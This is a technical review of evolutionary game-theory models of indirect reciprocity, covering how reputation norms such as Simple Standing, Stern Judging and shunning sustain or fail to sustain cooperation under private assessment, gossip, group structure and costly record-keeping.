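Gossip is a plausible source of agreement, because learning about people first-hand takes time and can mean being exploited by them. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* notes that researchers have argued gossip evolved as an easier and less risky way of getting the same information.

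However, the players in the model always pass on their true opinions. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that explanations linking gossip to cooperation are valid only if gossip contains real information. False rumours could produce complete agreement in terms of α_G and still destroy cooperation. If Alice's reputation depends on what people invent about her, helping hardly changes it, and Δ_G falls towards zero.

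### Announced reputations

A public institution can announce one observer's verdict on each donor to everyone, so that players agree without having to talk to each other. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin modelled such institutions in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021).

If everyone adopts the verdict, h_G is 1 even if the verdict is wrong. A mistaken verdict does little harm because donors and observers share it.

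A norm can be stable even if players follow the institution only some of the time. Suppose each player adopts an announced verdict with probability s, and otherwise judges by an act that only it has seen. Alice's and Charlie's opinions of Bob then come from the same verdict with probability s², and are independent otherwise. The formula for gossip applies, with 1 − s² in place of e^(−τ). With b/c = 3 and μ = 0.02, Stern Judging is stable once players take about 42 per cent of their opinions from the institution, and Simple Standing once they take about 80 per cent.

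### Norms between Simple Standing and Stern Judging

The two norms differ only in how they judge help given to a bad recipient. Approving of it settles disagreements but lets unconditional cooperators keep a good reputation. Condemning it gives them a bad reputation but also spreads disagreements.

Observers could also approve of such help some of the time. Murase and Hilbe simulated norms of this kind in a group of 100 with simultaneous observation and μ = 0.02, varying the probability of approval from 0 to 1. Both h and h_G rose quickly as approval became more likely. When observers approved half the time, about 90 per cent of opinions were good. By the formulas above, that makes conditional cooperators stable for b/c between roughly 1.15 and 3, a wider range than under Simple Standing. As approval became even more likely, the upper limit fell towards that of Simple Standing.

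Murase and Hilbe also kept approval at one half and varied the probability that each player observes an act. The window narrowed as observation became rarer and disappeared as the model approached solitary observation.

Some of the leading eight norms achieve a similar compromise without randomness by making the judgement depend on the donor's own reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki sorted the eight into three groups according to how observers judge help given to a bad recipient. The table summarizes their results for simultaneous observation when assessment errors are rare.

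| Judgement of a good donor who helps a bad recipient | Judgement of a bad donor who helps a bad recipient | Number of norms | Level of cooperation | Stable against both free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good or bad | 4, including Simple Standing and Staying | nearly full | b/c between 1 and 2 |
| bad | good | 2 | about 80% | a wider range of b/c |
| bad | bad | 2, including Stern Judging | at most 50% | Stern Judging never, the other norm only if b/c is above about 5 to 10 |

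Staying is stable under the widest range of conditions when assessment is public, but here it has the same narrow window as Simple Standing.

Under the two norms in the middle row, observers disapprove of a good donor who helps a bad recipient, so unconditional cooperators sometimes get a bad reputation. This also spreads disagreement, since observers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor. But observers approve when a bad donor helps anyone, which stops the disagreement from spreading further. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki describe a trade-off between the level of cooperation and resistance to unconditional cooperators. They would like experiments to test whether people in real societies approve of helping someone with a bad reputation.

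### Mutants that judge differently

The conditions on α_G and α_B cover mutants who act differently from the residents but judge in the same way. Covering these mutants is enough under public assessment. When opinions agree only partly, a mutant's own judgements also matter because they determine whom it helps. Murase and Hilbe acknowledge that a mutant might be able to invade if its assessment rule brings its opinions closer to those of the residents.

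Fujimoto and Ohtsuki studied the opposite case, in which all players are conditional cooperators and mutants differ only in how they judge. They tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against each other under simultaneous observation. Only Simple Standing, Shunning and a rule that considers everybody bad could resist every other rule. Shunning did so only in a narrow range and with little cooperation.

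At an error rate of 10 per cent, Simple Standing resisted all 15 other rules when b/c was between 1.92 and 4.38. The limits for mutants who only act differently are 1.44 and 2.18 at the same error rate.

Mutants using Image Scoring raise the lower limit on b/c. They refuse to help players who have justifiably refused others, while the residents usually help such players. About 76 per cent of observers consider these players good, compared with 90 per cent for players who have just helped someone. Helping them therefore earns less, and when the benefit is low it isn't worth the cost. Image Scoring mutants are also slightly better at spotting the players whom nearly everyone considers bad. They invade when b/c is below 1.92, including in a range where defectors cannot.

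The upper limit is higher because a mutant that tries to consider everyone good still makes mistakes. It refuses one recipient in ten at random, and observers usually blame it for this. An unconditional cooperator that ignores reputations never makes these refusals, and it can invade as soon as b/c is above 2.18. The gap is far wider with a 2 per cent error rate, where the mutant that tries to consider everyone good can invade only when b/c is above about 14, while the one that ignores reputations can still invade above 2.

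If both kinds of mutant can appear, Simple Standing is therefore stable at a 10 per cent error rate only if b/c is between about 1.92 and 2.18. This range applies only to second-order rules and to players who help everyone or no one.

### The price of agreement

These models assume that watching, gossiping and consulting an institution don't reduce a player's payoff. Murase and Hilbe note that these activities may do so, which could affect whether cooperation is stable. They leave open how ways of reaching agreement would evolve alongside social norms.

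Their formulas show how much agreement is worth to one player. Among conditional cooperators, α_G rises with h_G whenever helping good recipients earns more than helping bad ones, so a mutant does better the more closely its opinions match those of its observers. Under Simple Standing with μ = 0.02, h_G = 0.98, b = 1.5 and c = 1, inside the stable window, Alice earns 0.481 for each turn as donor and recipient. If she always knew Charlie's opinion of Bob before deciding, she would earn 0.509. Finding out is therefore worth at most 0.028 per turn to her, less than 3 per cent of the cost of helping.

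## Populations in which conditional and unconditional cooperators coexist

Under solitary observation, unconditional cooperators can invade a population that uses Simple Standing without replacing it, and they do damage only if they become common enough for defectors to exploit. Cooperation may therefore survive without a norm that excludes both kinds of free rider, as long as conditional and unconditional cooperators settle into a mixture that defectors can't invade.

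### Replicator dynamics with three strategies

To find out whether such a mixture lasts, theorists follow the shares of three strategies over time: x for unconditional cooperators, y for defectors and z for conditional cooperators. In replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. For unconditional cooperators,

ẋ = x(P_X − P̄),

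where ẋ is the rate at which their share changes, P_X is their payoff and P̄ is the average payoff. The other two shares follow equations of the same form. The population is infinitely large, so chance plays no part. A mixture is at rest when all the strategies in it earn the same. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, such as the arrival of a few defectors.

Okada uses the payoffs

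P_X = b(x + zg_X) − c

P_Y = b(x + zg_Y)

P_Z = b(x + zg_Z) − cg.

Here g_X, g_Y and g_Z are the probabilities that a conditional cooperator considers a player of type X, Y or Z good, and g is the average over the whole population. Unconditional cooperators help everyone, so a player's reputation affects only the help they get from conditional cooperators.

### Okada's three dilemmas

Okada argues that a norm has to solve three problems. It must detect players who never help (the social dilemma) and let donors refuse defectors without losing their own good reputation (the scoring dilemma). Under private assessment, it must also handle what Okada calls the dilemma of punishment, in which a donor who justifiably refuses someone looks like a defector to an observer who considers that person good.

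To find rules that solve all three, Okada gave observers four possible responses to an act: judge the donor good, judge it bad, keep the old opinion or reverse it. A rule assigns one response to each of four situations, in which the donor helps or refuses a recipient whom the observer considers good or bad, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. These are the same 256 that Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched, written differently. Okada tested them under private assessment with a finite number of observers per act. In an infinite population, this keeps opinions of players of the same type independent. Donors who meant to help failed 1 per cent of the time, and observers reversed 1 per cent of their judgements.

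Okada looked for stable points with a high level of cooperation. Several of the rules that have such points belong to the leading eight (L1 to L8). The last column shows the lowest benefit at which Okada reports stable cooperation, with c = 1.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Works from b = |
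|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good | 1.2 |
| L4 | good | bad | unchanged | good | 1.2 |
| L1 | good | bad | good | unchanged | 1.5 |
| Staying (L7) | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged | 1.5 |
| Second family | good | unchanged | good or unchanged | any response | 2 |

Stern Judging is missing from the table because it can't sustain cooperation under private assessment. No rule in the table lowers a donor's reputation for helping a bad recipient. Okada calls this the principle of generosity. Donors who punish will sometimes be blamed for it, so they need a reliable way to recover. Under Stern Judging, their next act of help may get them blamed again.

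### How the mixture settles

Unconditional cooperators can invade under the first four rules. In the earlier Simple Standing example, with b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error of 0.02, a lone unconditional cooperator gains 0.315 from its better reputation and loses 0.125 by helping more.

As unconditional cooperators spread, the extra help they receive for their better reputations shrinks faster than the amount conditional cooperators save by refusing to help players they consider bad. Fewer players pay attention to reputations, so a good one brings in less help. Reputations also become more alike, because players who never refuse anyone don't create new disagreements. When conditional cooperators make up 36 per cent of the population, they have a good reputation 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for unconditional cooperators. They lose 0.03 in help as a result, and save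 the same 0.03 by refusing the 3 per cent of players they consider bad. If their share falls further, they earn more than unconditional cooperators, so it rises again.

Everyone in this mixture earns 1.978, compared with 1.75 in a population of conditional cooperators alone. The next table gives the mixture for other values of the benefit.

| Benefit b | Share of conditional cooperators | Payoff of both types of cooperator | Payoff of a rare defector |
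|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 99% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.978 | 1.972 |
| 5 | 21% | 3.979 | 3.975 |

Defectors earn slightly less than the cooperators in every row. Before defectors arrive, nearly all bad reputations come from mistakes, and observers can hardly tell a conditional cooperator's refusals from random ones. So when refusing 3 per cent of recipients gives the same payoff as refusing nobody, refusing everybody gives almost the same payoff.

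When defectors are more common, a rise in the share of conditional cooperators protects the mixture. Suppose defectors suddenly replace 5 per cent of the players in the population with b = 3. Defectors then earn 1.918, conditional cooperators 1.872 and unconditional cooperators 1.829, against an average of 1.849, so both defectors and conditional cooperators spread. Conditional cooperators do well because most of the recipients they now refuse are defectors, whom about nine observers in ten also consider bad. They therefore save the cost of helping and rarely harm their reputations. Once conditional cooperators reach about 37 per cent, defectors earn less than the average and start to die out. The conditional cooperators' share then falls back to 36 per cent.

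Okada concludes that conditional and unconditional cooperators play different roles in maintaining cooperation, and suggests that this may explain why unconditional cooperators exist.

In the second family, an observer who sees a donor refuse a good recipient keeps its old opinion of the donor. Okada compares this to assuming that a good person who turns away another good person must have a hidden reason, while the same act by a bad person only confirms their bad reputation. Conditional cooperators therefore lose almost nothing by refusing someone whom the observer considers good.

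In the version where refusing a bad recipient earns a bad reputation, again with b = 3 and an error of 0.02, residents earn 1.958, unconditional cooperators 1.94 and defectors 1. Neither free rider can invade, even though opinions are independent. Murase and Hilbe's proof that one of them can always invade does not apply here, because it covers second-order rules and this rule also uses the observer's previous opinion of the donor. The second family's drawbacks, according to Okada, are that it needs a higher benefit and that the population reaches cooperation from a smaller range of starting mixtures.

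### Mixtures without reputations

Economists have found similar mixtures in a model without "good" or "bad" labels. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019), each player has a public record of whether it helped in the last round and whether the player it met then had helped in the round before that. A strategy specifies whether to help someone with each of the four possible records, so there are 16 strategies. Donors sometimes fail to help and sometimes misread a record.

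Gaudeul and colleagues worked out every stable state. Universal defection is always one of them. Only two sets of cooperative mixtures are stable, and both include unconditional cooperators. No strategy can sustain cooperation alone.

When errors are very rare, the type of mixture depends on the ratio of benefit to cost:

- Above 5, unconditional cooperators live alongside players who refuse only those who refused a helper. The second strategy is close to Simple Standing, since it excuses anyone who refused a person who had also refused.
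- Between 2 and 5, two more strategies join them. One refuses everybody who refused last time. The other, which looks odd, refuses only those who refused a refuser.
- Below 2, only universal defection is stable.

With b/c = 3 and an error rate of 2 per cent for both kinds of mistake, unconditional cooperators make up between 1 and 26 per cent of the population and the standing-like players between 50 and 74 per cent. The shares are ranges because every mixture along a line is stationary, so chance can move the population along the line.

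Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the prediction on 168 people, in groups of 12, with b/c at 5 or 2.5. In the last round, each participant stated what they would do for each of the four records. The four predicted strategies accounted for 81 per cent of the answers when b/c was 5 and 73 per cent when it was 2.5, compared with the 25 per cent expected if people chose at random among the 16 strategies. Unconditional cooperators made up 27 and 30 per cent, respectively. The model does not predict the 7 and 14 per cent who never helped, and Gaudeul and colleagues found more of them than mistakes could explain.

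### When chance decides

Real populations are finite, so a strategy can take over by luck even if it does slightly worse than another. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated 50 players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each onlooker saw an act with probability 0.9 and misread it with probability 0.05. Players sometimes compared themselves with a randomly chosen player, and were more likely to copy that player if it earned more. Very occasionally, one tried a new strategy. Hilbe and colleagues had each of the leading eight norms compete with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, and calculated how much of the time the population would spend on each strategy.

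| Norm | Time spent on the norm | Time spent on unconditional cooperation | Time spent on unconditional defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent Standing (L2) | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L1 | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| Staying (L7) | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Judging (L8) | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Simple Standing, L4, L5 and Stern Judging | under 1% each | 0.1% or less | over 99% |

Judging's 50 per cent is worth nothing, because its followers end up considering everyone bad and never help.

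Populations of L1 or Staying players go through a cycle. A single unconditional cooperator takes over a population of L1 players with probability 0.097, nearly five times the probability expected by chance alone. A single defector then takes over the unconditional cooperators with probability 0.668. A single L1 player takes over a population of defectors with probability only 0.043. This is still higher than expected by chance, but defectors are replaced slowly, so the population spends most of its time defecting.

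Simple Standing, which does well in Okada's model, is almost absent here. It can't become established among defectors because a bad player becomes good by refusing another bad player, so defectors keep regaining good reputations by refusing each other. When Hilbe and colleagues mixed the three strategies in equal parts, players using Simple Standing considered 31 per cent of defectors good, compared with 7.5 per cent for players using L1. Okada's results concern whether a cooperative mixture persists once it exists, but a population that starts with mostly defectors may never reach it.

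The results also depend on how often new strategies appear. Hilbe and colleagues assumed that new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives, which rules out lasting mixtures. When they raised the rate to 1 per cent of updates, populations with L1, Consistent Standing or Staying spent long periods as mixtures of the norm's followers and unconditional cooperators. Cooperation was highest when the rate was between 1 and 10 per cent. Defectors could still invade the mixtures with L1 and Staying by chance.

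Consistent Standing does best because it keeps unconditional cooperators out. Only one action earns a good reputation in each situation, and a good donor who helps a bad recipient loses its good reputation. This strictness also makes disagreements about reputations last, so average cooperation rarely exceeds 65 per cent, although the norm is in use almost 90 per cent of the time.

Hilbe and colleagues studied these disagreements by starting with a population in which everyone considers everyone good, except that one player considers one other bad. If no further mistakes happen and everyone sees everything, 50 players using L1 or Simple Standing return to full agreement in 49 to 57 rounds on average. Under Stern Judging, recovery takes about 175 rounds when it happens, but one time in fifty the population never recovers. The player who started the disagreement then permanently considers all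 the others bad, and they consider that player bad.

### Scores instead of labels

One possible remedy is for players to be more forgiving. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, let each player overlook bad acts at random 5 per cent of the time. This made matters worse, as L1 players considered each other bad 12.5 per cent of the time instead of 11.6, and defectors good 13.9 per cent of the time instead of 7.5. One observer could forgive an act that another condemned, which created new disagreements. Okada's principle of generosity doesn't have this problem, because it is part of a rule that everyone shares. Occasionally helping a bad recipient worked slightly better than occasionally overlooking a bad act, but neither led to full cooperation.

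Graded reputations work better than simple good-or-bad ones. In the model of Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, 2023), each player keeps a score for everyone else, from −5 to +5. A good act adds one point, a bad act subtracts one, and a player with a score of 0 or more counts as good. A player with a score of 4 can therefore be misjudged several times and still count as good, while a constant defector falls to −5 and stays there.

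The new simulations used the same group size, payoffs and error rate as those from 2018. When L1, Consistent Standing or Staying competed with the two unconditional strategies, populations now used it more than 80 per cent of the time. Cooperation reached almost 90 per cent, and it stayed above 80 per cent when observers misread one act in ten. Judging, which had produced no cooperation before, also improved. Simple Standing, L4, L5 and Stern Judging still failed, because they all let a bad player gain a point by refusing another bad player. Schmid and colleagues call such norms gullible and argue that a successful norm must not be gullible.

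Finer scales aren't always better. A long scale protects good players from mistakes, but wrong opinions also take longer to correct, and cooperators keep helping a defector in the meantime. When Schmid and colleagues moved from two levels to three, Consistent Standing's share of the time fell from 89 to 46 per cent.

Graded scores don't exclude unconditional cooperators. In these simulations, unconditional cooperators and players following each successful norm replaced one another about as often as expected by chance. Cooperation increased because players following the norm became better at displacing defectors, so the population spent less time in the part of the cycle when defectors were common.

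### More rivals

All these simulations included only three strategies, and Okada acknowledges the same limitation. In Okada's second family, a mutant outside those three can do better than the residents by ignoring reputations and flipping a coin to decide whether to help. In the example above, the residents earn 1.958, while this mutant has a good reputation 94 per cent of the time and earns 2.33. It can refuse good recipients half the time because observers who already consider it good don't change their minds when it refuses, and its occasional help restores its reputation if it becomes bad. A norm that excludes players who always help and players who never help can therefore be very vulnerable to players who help some of the time.

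Hilbe and colleagues found a similar gap in Consistent Standing. They tested it against the unconditional strategies and the twelve strategies that differ from it in one detail. It resists defectors when b is above about 1.5 and unconditional cooperators when b is below about 5. But between those values, it can be invaded by a mutant that judges a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

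In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) let all 2,080 distinct third-order strategies compete instead of choosing rivals by hand. Comparing every pair took about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer. Cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. Norms such as L1 could replace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then drifted in, either directly or after another norm had replaced the earlier one, and defectors followed.

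The additional strategies also helped some norms. Simple Standing almost never replaces defectors, but it can replace Consistent Standing, L1 or Staying after one of them has replaced the defectors. It was therefore among the more common cooperative norms in the full competition, although it had failed when only three strategies competed.

### Dividing the population into groups

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. Players helped and judged only members of their own group. They usually copied members of their own group too, but occasionally someone from another group. Cooperation was now almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates, as long as third-order strategies were available. With only second-order strategies, it tended to stay below 50 per cent. L1 and a close variant became the most common norms in a typical run.

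Unconditional cooperators no longer caused a collapse, because a small fraction of groups went on defecting. Defectors in those groups earn nothing, but imitation is imperfect. With b = 3, c = 1 and the strength of imitation that Murase and Hilbe used, a member of a group of unconditional cooperators who compares payoffs with such a defector copies it about 12 per cent of the time. The new defector then takes over the group with probability 0.65. Groups of unconditional cooperators therefore keep turning into groups of defectors before unconditional cooperation can spread far. Defectors hardly ever take over L1 groups, and members of L1 groups can spread L1 to the defecting groups.

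This requires many groups. With too few, Murase and Hilbe found that the population returned to defection.

### Random cooperators in a mixture

The 2,080 strategies exclude random helping, because each specifies a definite act for every situation. When opinions are independent, players who help at random can drift into a population that follows a single norm, but Murase and Hilbe leave open whether they can also drift into a mixture.

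In the Simple Standing mixture with b = 3, conditional cooperators help 97 per cent of recipients. A player who helps the same share at random earns about 0.0002 less. Selection therefore works against random cooperators, but so weakly that chance would matter far more in any population of ordinary size.

The difference grows when defectors are present. With 5 per cent defectors, a random cooperator who helps as often as the conditional cooperators earns 0.036 less than they do, about 200 times the earlier difference. Conditional cooperators now mostly refuse players whom others also consider bad, while random cooperators mostly refuse players in good standing and are blamed for it. Whether a mixture can withstand random cooperators therefore depends on how often defectors appear. If defectors are absent for long, the number of conditional cooperators can fall by chance, and too few may remain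 to resist the next defectors.

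## Free riding on the cost of judging, excluding and punishing

An unconditional cooperator is an unusual free rider because it gives up more payoff than the conditional cooperators who protect it. Second-order free riders in the other senses of the term save something that their neighbours give up. They may contribute to a common good without doing anything about people who don't, consult reputations without paying for the records, or leave punishment to others. In models of indirect reciprocity, free riders benefit from such a saving only if they keep their good reputation.

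### Refusing help to people who don't contribute

A common good benefits everyone in a group, including members who contributed nothing, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. Punishment can change this, but punishers usually give up some of their own payoff. If nobody makes mistakes, everyone contributes and the punishers never have to act. If people sometimes fail to contribute by accident, the punishers do have to act, which leaves them with a lower payoff than members who contribute without punishing. Punishers then become rarer until defectors can invade.

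Panchanathan and Boyd designed their 2004 model to avoid this. They divide a large population into random groups of n people who interact in two stages. In the first stage, each member decides once whether to contribute to a common good. Contributing costs the member C and creates a benefit B, which the other n − 1 members share equally. The second stage consists of repeated periods of mutual aid. In each period, one random member needs help, and every other member can give that person a benefit b at a personal cost c. Another period follows with probability w, so the stage lasts 1/(1 − w) periods on average.

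A member's standing links the two stages. Everyone starts in good standing, and a member who doesn't contribute loses it permanently. A contributor loses it by failing to help someone in good standing, but regains it by helping in a later period. A member who intends to help fails to do so with probability e. Everyone in the group knows what everyone else did and agrees on who made a mistake.

| Strategy | Contributes to the common good | Whom it helps afterwards |
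|---|---|---|
| Defector | no | nobody |
| Cooperator | yes | everyone |
| Shunner | yes | members in good standing, and never those who didn't contribute |
| Reciprocator | no | members who help others, whether or not they contributed |

When nearly everyone is a Shunner, Defectors can't invade if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

The left side is a Shunner's total gain from mutual aid, the help it receives minus the help it gives. A Defector saves C but forgoes this gain. In Panchanathan and Boyd's example, groups have 100 members, b = 2, c = 1, C = 5, e = 0.05 and mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average. The left side is then 17.9, well above C. The condition would still hold if mutual aid lasted only six periods.

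The benefit B doesn't appear in the condition, because Defectors and Shunners receive the same share of what others contribute. Shunners can therefore sustain any behavior that costs less than mutual aid is worth, even one that costs the contributor more than it benefits the group.

Shunners also keep out Cooperators, because they save by not helping members whom a mistake has put in bad standing, about one in twenty after the first period. In the example, Shunners save about 0.89 over the whole game.

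Universal defection is also stable. With the same numbers and random groups, Shunners do better than Defectors only once they make up about 28 per cent of the population. Panchanathan and Boyd show that Shunners can spread from a much smaller share if members of a group are slightly more likely than chance to share a strategy. The longer mutual aid lasts, the smaller this tendency needs to be.

### Contributors who never help

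None of the four strategies contributes in the first stage and then refuses to help anyone in the second. The political scientist James Fowler objected to this omission in 2005. Such a player, a second-round defector, looks like a good member of the group because it contributed, so it receives help without giving any. If these players spread, they would destroy the mutual aid that makes contributing worthwhile.

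Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply to the objection. The strength of the objection depends on what a player must do to stay in good standing. If contributing were enough, a second-round defector among Shunners in the example above would receive help worth 37.6 over the game and give none, while each Shunner would gain 18.8 after subtracting the cost of helping, so second-round defectors would spread.

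Under the 2004 rules, a player who contributes in the first stage but never helps in the second loses its good standing the first time it refuses someone who deserves help. It gives up 5 to contribute and receives help worth only about 1.9, most of it in the first period of helping, so it does worse than a plain Defector. Shunners can exclude such players because they keep track of behavior in both stages.

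Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) extended this model in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* and included players who contribute but never help. They found that strategies based on behavior in only one stage fail in the long run. If residents help everyone who contributed, other kinds of contributor can replace them, and full defectors can then invade. Contributors who help only those who both contributed and helped can keep defectors out.

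### Contributors who ignore what others contributed

A player can also contribute, help others and have a perfect record, but ignore whether anyone else contributed. Inaba and Takahashi (2019), in *Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, call this player a Cooperating-Reciprocator. They point out that Panchanathan and Boyd examined four of the eight strategies that the two stages allow, and that this one was also left out.

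As long as everyone contributes, a Cooperating-Reciprocator behaves exactly like a Shunner and earns the same, so it can become common through neutral invasion. Reciprocators can then stop contributing and still receive help from most of the group. Unconditional cooperators cause the same two-step collapse in the plain donation game.

Mistakes in the contribution stage can break the tie. If some members fail to contribute by accident, Shunners refuse to help them and save the cost of helping, while Cooperating-Reciprocators help them. The two types also begin to disagree about each other. A Cooperating-Reciprocator who sees a Shunner refuse to help a non-contributor who helps others considers the refusal unjustified.

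Inaba and Takahashi simulated groups of 100 players, with 20 rounds of the donation game after the contribution stage. Players had a 5 per cent chance of acting differently from what they intended and a 5 per cent chance of misreading what others did. If players made mistakes when contributing but read each other's acts correctly, Shunners who judged by standing kept Cooperating-Reciprocators out. If players also misread acts, Cooperating-Reciprocators invaded. Shunners who used Stern Judging, which Inaba and Takahashi call "kandori", withstood both kinds of mistake.

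Stern Judging works faster here because observers blame anyone who helps a bad recipient. A Shunner therefore stops helping a Cooperating-Reciprocator as soon as it sees that player help a non-contributor. Under standing, helping a non-contributor does not harm a player's reputation. A Cooperating-Reciprocator gets a bad reputation only after it refuses to help a Shunner who had refused to help a non-contributor.

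This success is surprising, because Stern Judging collapses in the plain donation game when players misread acts independently of each other, leaving Defectors with a good reputation half the time. Inaba and Takahashi note that their result conflicts with Ohtsuki and Iwasa's earlier finding that Stern Judging is unstable under errors of perception. They suggest this may be because Ohtsuki and Iwasa's players misjudged reputations, while theirs misread acts. The contribution stage also matters, because Shunners never help a player they have seen fail to contribute, so later disagreements about who helped whom can't restore a Defector's reputation. However, Inaba and Takahashi only let strategies with the same norm compete, and always started from a population of Shunners.

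### Getting people to care about contributions

Shunners have a harder time spreading among Reciprocators, who help each other but don't contribute to a common good. Panchanathan and Boyd think a population of Reciprocators is the more likely starting point, since mutual aid would probably develop before it was linked to anything else.

Let r measure how much likelier than chance group members are to share a strategy, with r = 0 for random groups and r = 1 for groups of identical players. If groups are large, nobody makes mistakes and r is small, rare Shunners spread among Reciprocators when

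r[B + (2bw − c)/(1 − w)] > C + (bw − c)/(1 − w).

The left side is the gain from meeting other Shunners, who contribute and give help. The right side is the cost of contributing plus the mutual aid that a Shunner loses because Reciprocators stop helping it. With b = 2, c = 1, B = 10 and C = 1, r must be above about 0.08 if mutual aid lasts two periods on average, and above 0.25 if it lasts ten. A longer game makes it easier for Shunners to invade Defectors but harder for them to invade Reciprocators.

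The cause is a disagreement about who deserves help. Shunners consider Reciprocators bad for not contributing and refuse to help them. Reciprocators ignore contributions, so they see this as a refusal to help a good person and stop helping the Shunners. Panchanathan and Boyd found a similar obstacle when a few members of a Shunner population try to switch the group to a different common good, for example from clearing forest to preserving it.

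They conclude that their model explains how contributions persist once people expect them, but not how that expectation arises. They suggest that competition between groups, or imitation of more successful groups, could favor Shunners, because groups of Shunners earn more if B is greater than C.

### Belonging to more than one group

The 2004 model has one group and one common good. Schnell and Muthukrishna let people belong to both a local group and a global group made up of all the local ones. Each player can contribute to the local good, the global good or neither. In their example, a contributor gives up 1 unit of payoff to create a benefit of 2 for the local group or 3 for the global group, which all members of that group share equally. Players then give and receive help only within their local group.

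With five local groups, each member's share of the common goods depends on who contributes to which:

| What the groups do | Share for members of the first group | Share for members of the other four groups |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute to the global good | 3 | 3 |
| The first group switches to its local good | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| All contribute to their local goods | 2 | 2 |

When the first group switches, each of its members gains 2 from the local good and loses only 0.6 from the global one, because the other groups bear most of the loss. The other groups have the same reason to switch, and once they all do, everyone gets 2 instead of 3. In general, a group gains by switching if the local benefit is greater than the global benefit divided by the number of local groups. To remove the incentive to switch in this example, the global good would have to return more than 10 for each contribution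 of 1.

Reputation doesn't prevent the switch, because members of the first group still consider each other good. Help comes only from inside their group, so they continue to receive it. A group that stopped both contributing and helping would lose its mutual aid. In the example, with help worth 3 at a cost of 1, this loss is large enough to keep defectors out.

If only a few members switch, the rest of their local group refuses to help them. By Schnell and Muthukrishna's formula, switching becomes worthwhile in this example when about 58 per cent of the local group switches together. The threshold is lower when there are more local groups, because each group then loses less from the global good.

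Schnell and Muthukrishna see corruption and nepotism as cases of this, in which people are loyal to family and friends at the expense of the wider society. They conclude that indirect reciprocity alone isn't sufficient for large-scale cooperation, but this relies on their assumption that people need help only from their local group. They expect more global cooperation when people interact across group boundaries or move between groups. They found the same general pattern for all the leading eight norms, but didn't study mistakes in what people know about each other's reputations.

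### The cost of finding out who is good

Conditional cooperators need to know whom to refuse, so somebody has to watch people, judge them and keep records. Sasaki and colleagues credit Suzuki and Kimura (2013) with showing that players who use the records without contributing to them easily destabilize cooperation.

In Sasaki and colleagues' model, all conditional cooperators rely on reputations assigned by a single system. Some pay a fee k for the system and others evade the fee. Both help the same recipients, so they have equally good reputations and receive the same amount of help. The evader therefore earns k more than the payer under any norm, however large the benefit of being helped. Eventually nobody pays, the system shuts down, and conditional cooperators can no longer tell whom to refuse.

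No rule for judging donors, including Stern Judging, distinguishes evaders from payers, because the two behave identically as donors. Sasaki and colleagues add a stage before the donation game in which players can pay the fee. The system labels payers "nice" and evaders "nasty". Conditional cooperators then help only recipients who are both good and nice, and refusing anyone else doesn't harm the donor's reputation. Sasaki and colleagues call this "pre-assessment" and took the idea from pool punishment, in which people pay into a fund for punishment before they know whether anyone will defect.

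The table gives payoffs when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator who pays, with b = 3, c = 1, a fee of 0.3 and Simple Standing. Donors who mean to help fail 1 per cent of the time, and there are no other mistakes.

| Player | Payoff without pre-assessment | Payoff with pre-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator who pays the fee | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Conditional cooperator who evades it | 1.96 | −0.98 |
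| Unconditional cooperator who evades it | 1.95 | −0.99 |
| Defector | 0.03 | 0 |

With pre-assessment, evaders get no help but still help others, so defectors become the most dangerous rivals. Paying conditional cooperators are stable against them, under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, if

(b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e) > k,

where e is the probability that a donor fails to help by mistake. In the example the fee can be anything up to 1.96. It must be lower than what a player gains from taking part in mutual help, much as the cost of contributing must be in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, and Sasaki and colleagues compare the fee to a contribution to a common good.

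Payers also need to be common enough at the start. In a population of only payers and defectors, with a fee of 0.3, payers do better than defectors once they make up about 15 per cent of the population when b = 3, but only above 61 per cent when b = 1.5. When Sasaki and colleagues included all four strategies and set b at 1.5, about 61.5 per cent of possible starting mixtures led to a population made up entirely of payers.

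The table omits an unconditional cooperator who pays the fee. This player would earn 1.65, slightly less than the residents, because it also helps the few players in bad standing. A conditional cooperator who pays the fee but also helps good players who don't pay is harder to exclude. Sasaki and colleagues call it a "nonlinking" discriminator. If everyone pays, it behaves the same as the residents and can spread by chance, just as Cooperating-Reciprocators can among Shunners.

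Mistakes in the labels may again solve the problem. If the system wrongly labels 5 per cent of payers nasty, the residents refuse to help these players and keep their good reputations, while nonlinking players help them and earn about 0.05 less than the residents. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results that support this. Such mistakes hardly weaken the system, since the residents still earn 1.56, compared with 0.01 for a defector.

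Pre-assessment judges people on whether they have paid, which is easier to observe than a refusal to help. Payment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a third person, so observers don't have to work out whether a failure to pay was justified. But pre-assessment requires a central system that reliably records payments, and donors who all use it.

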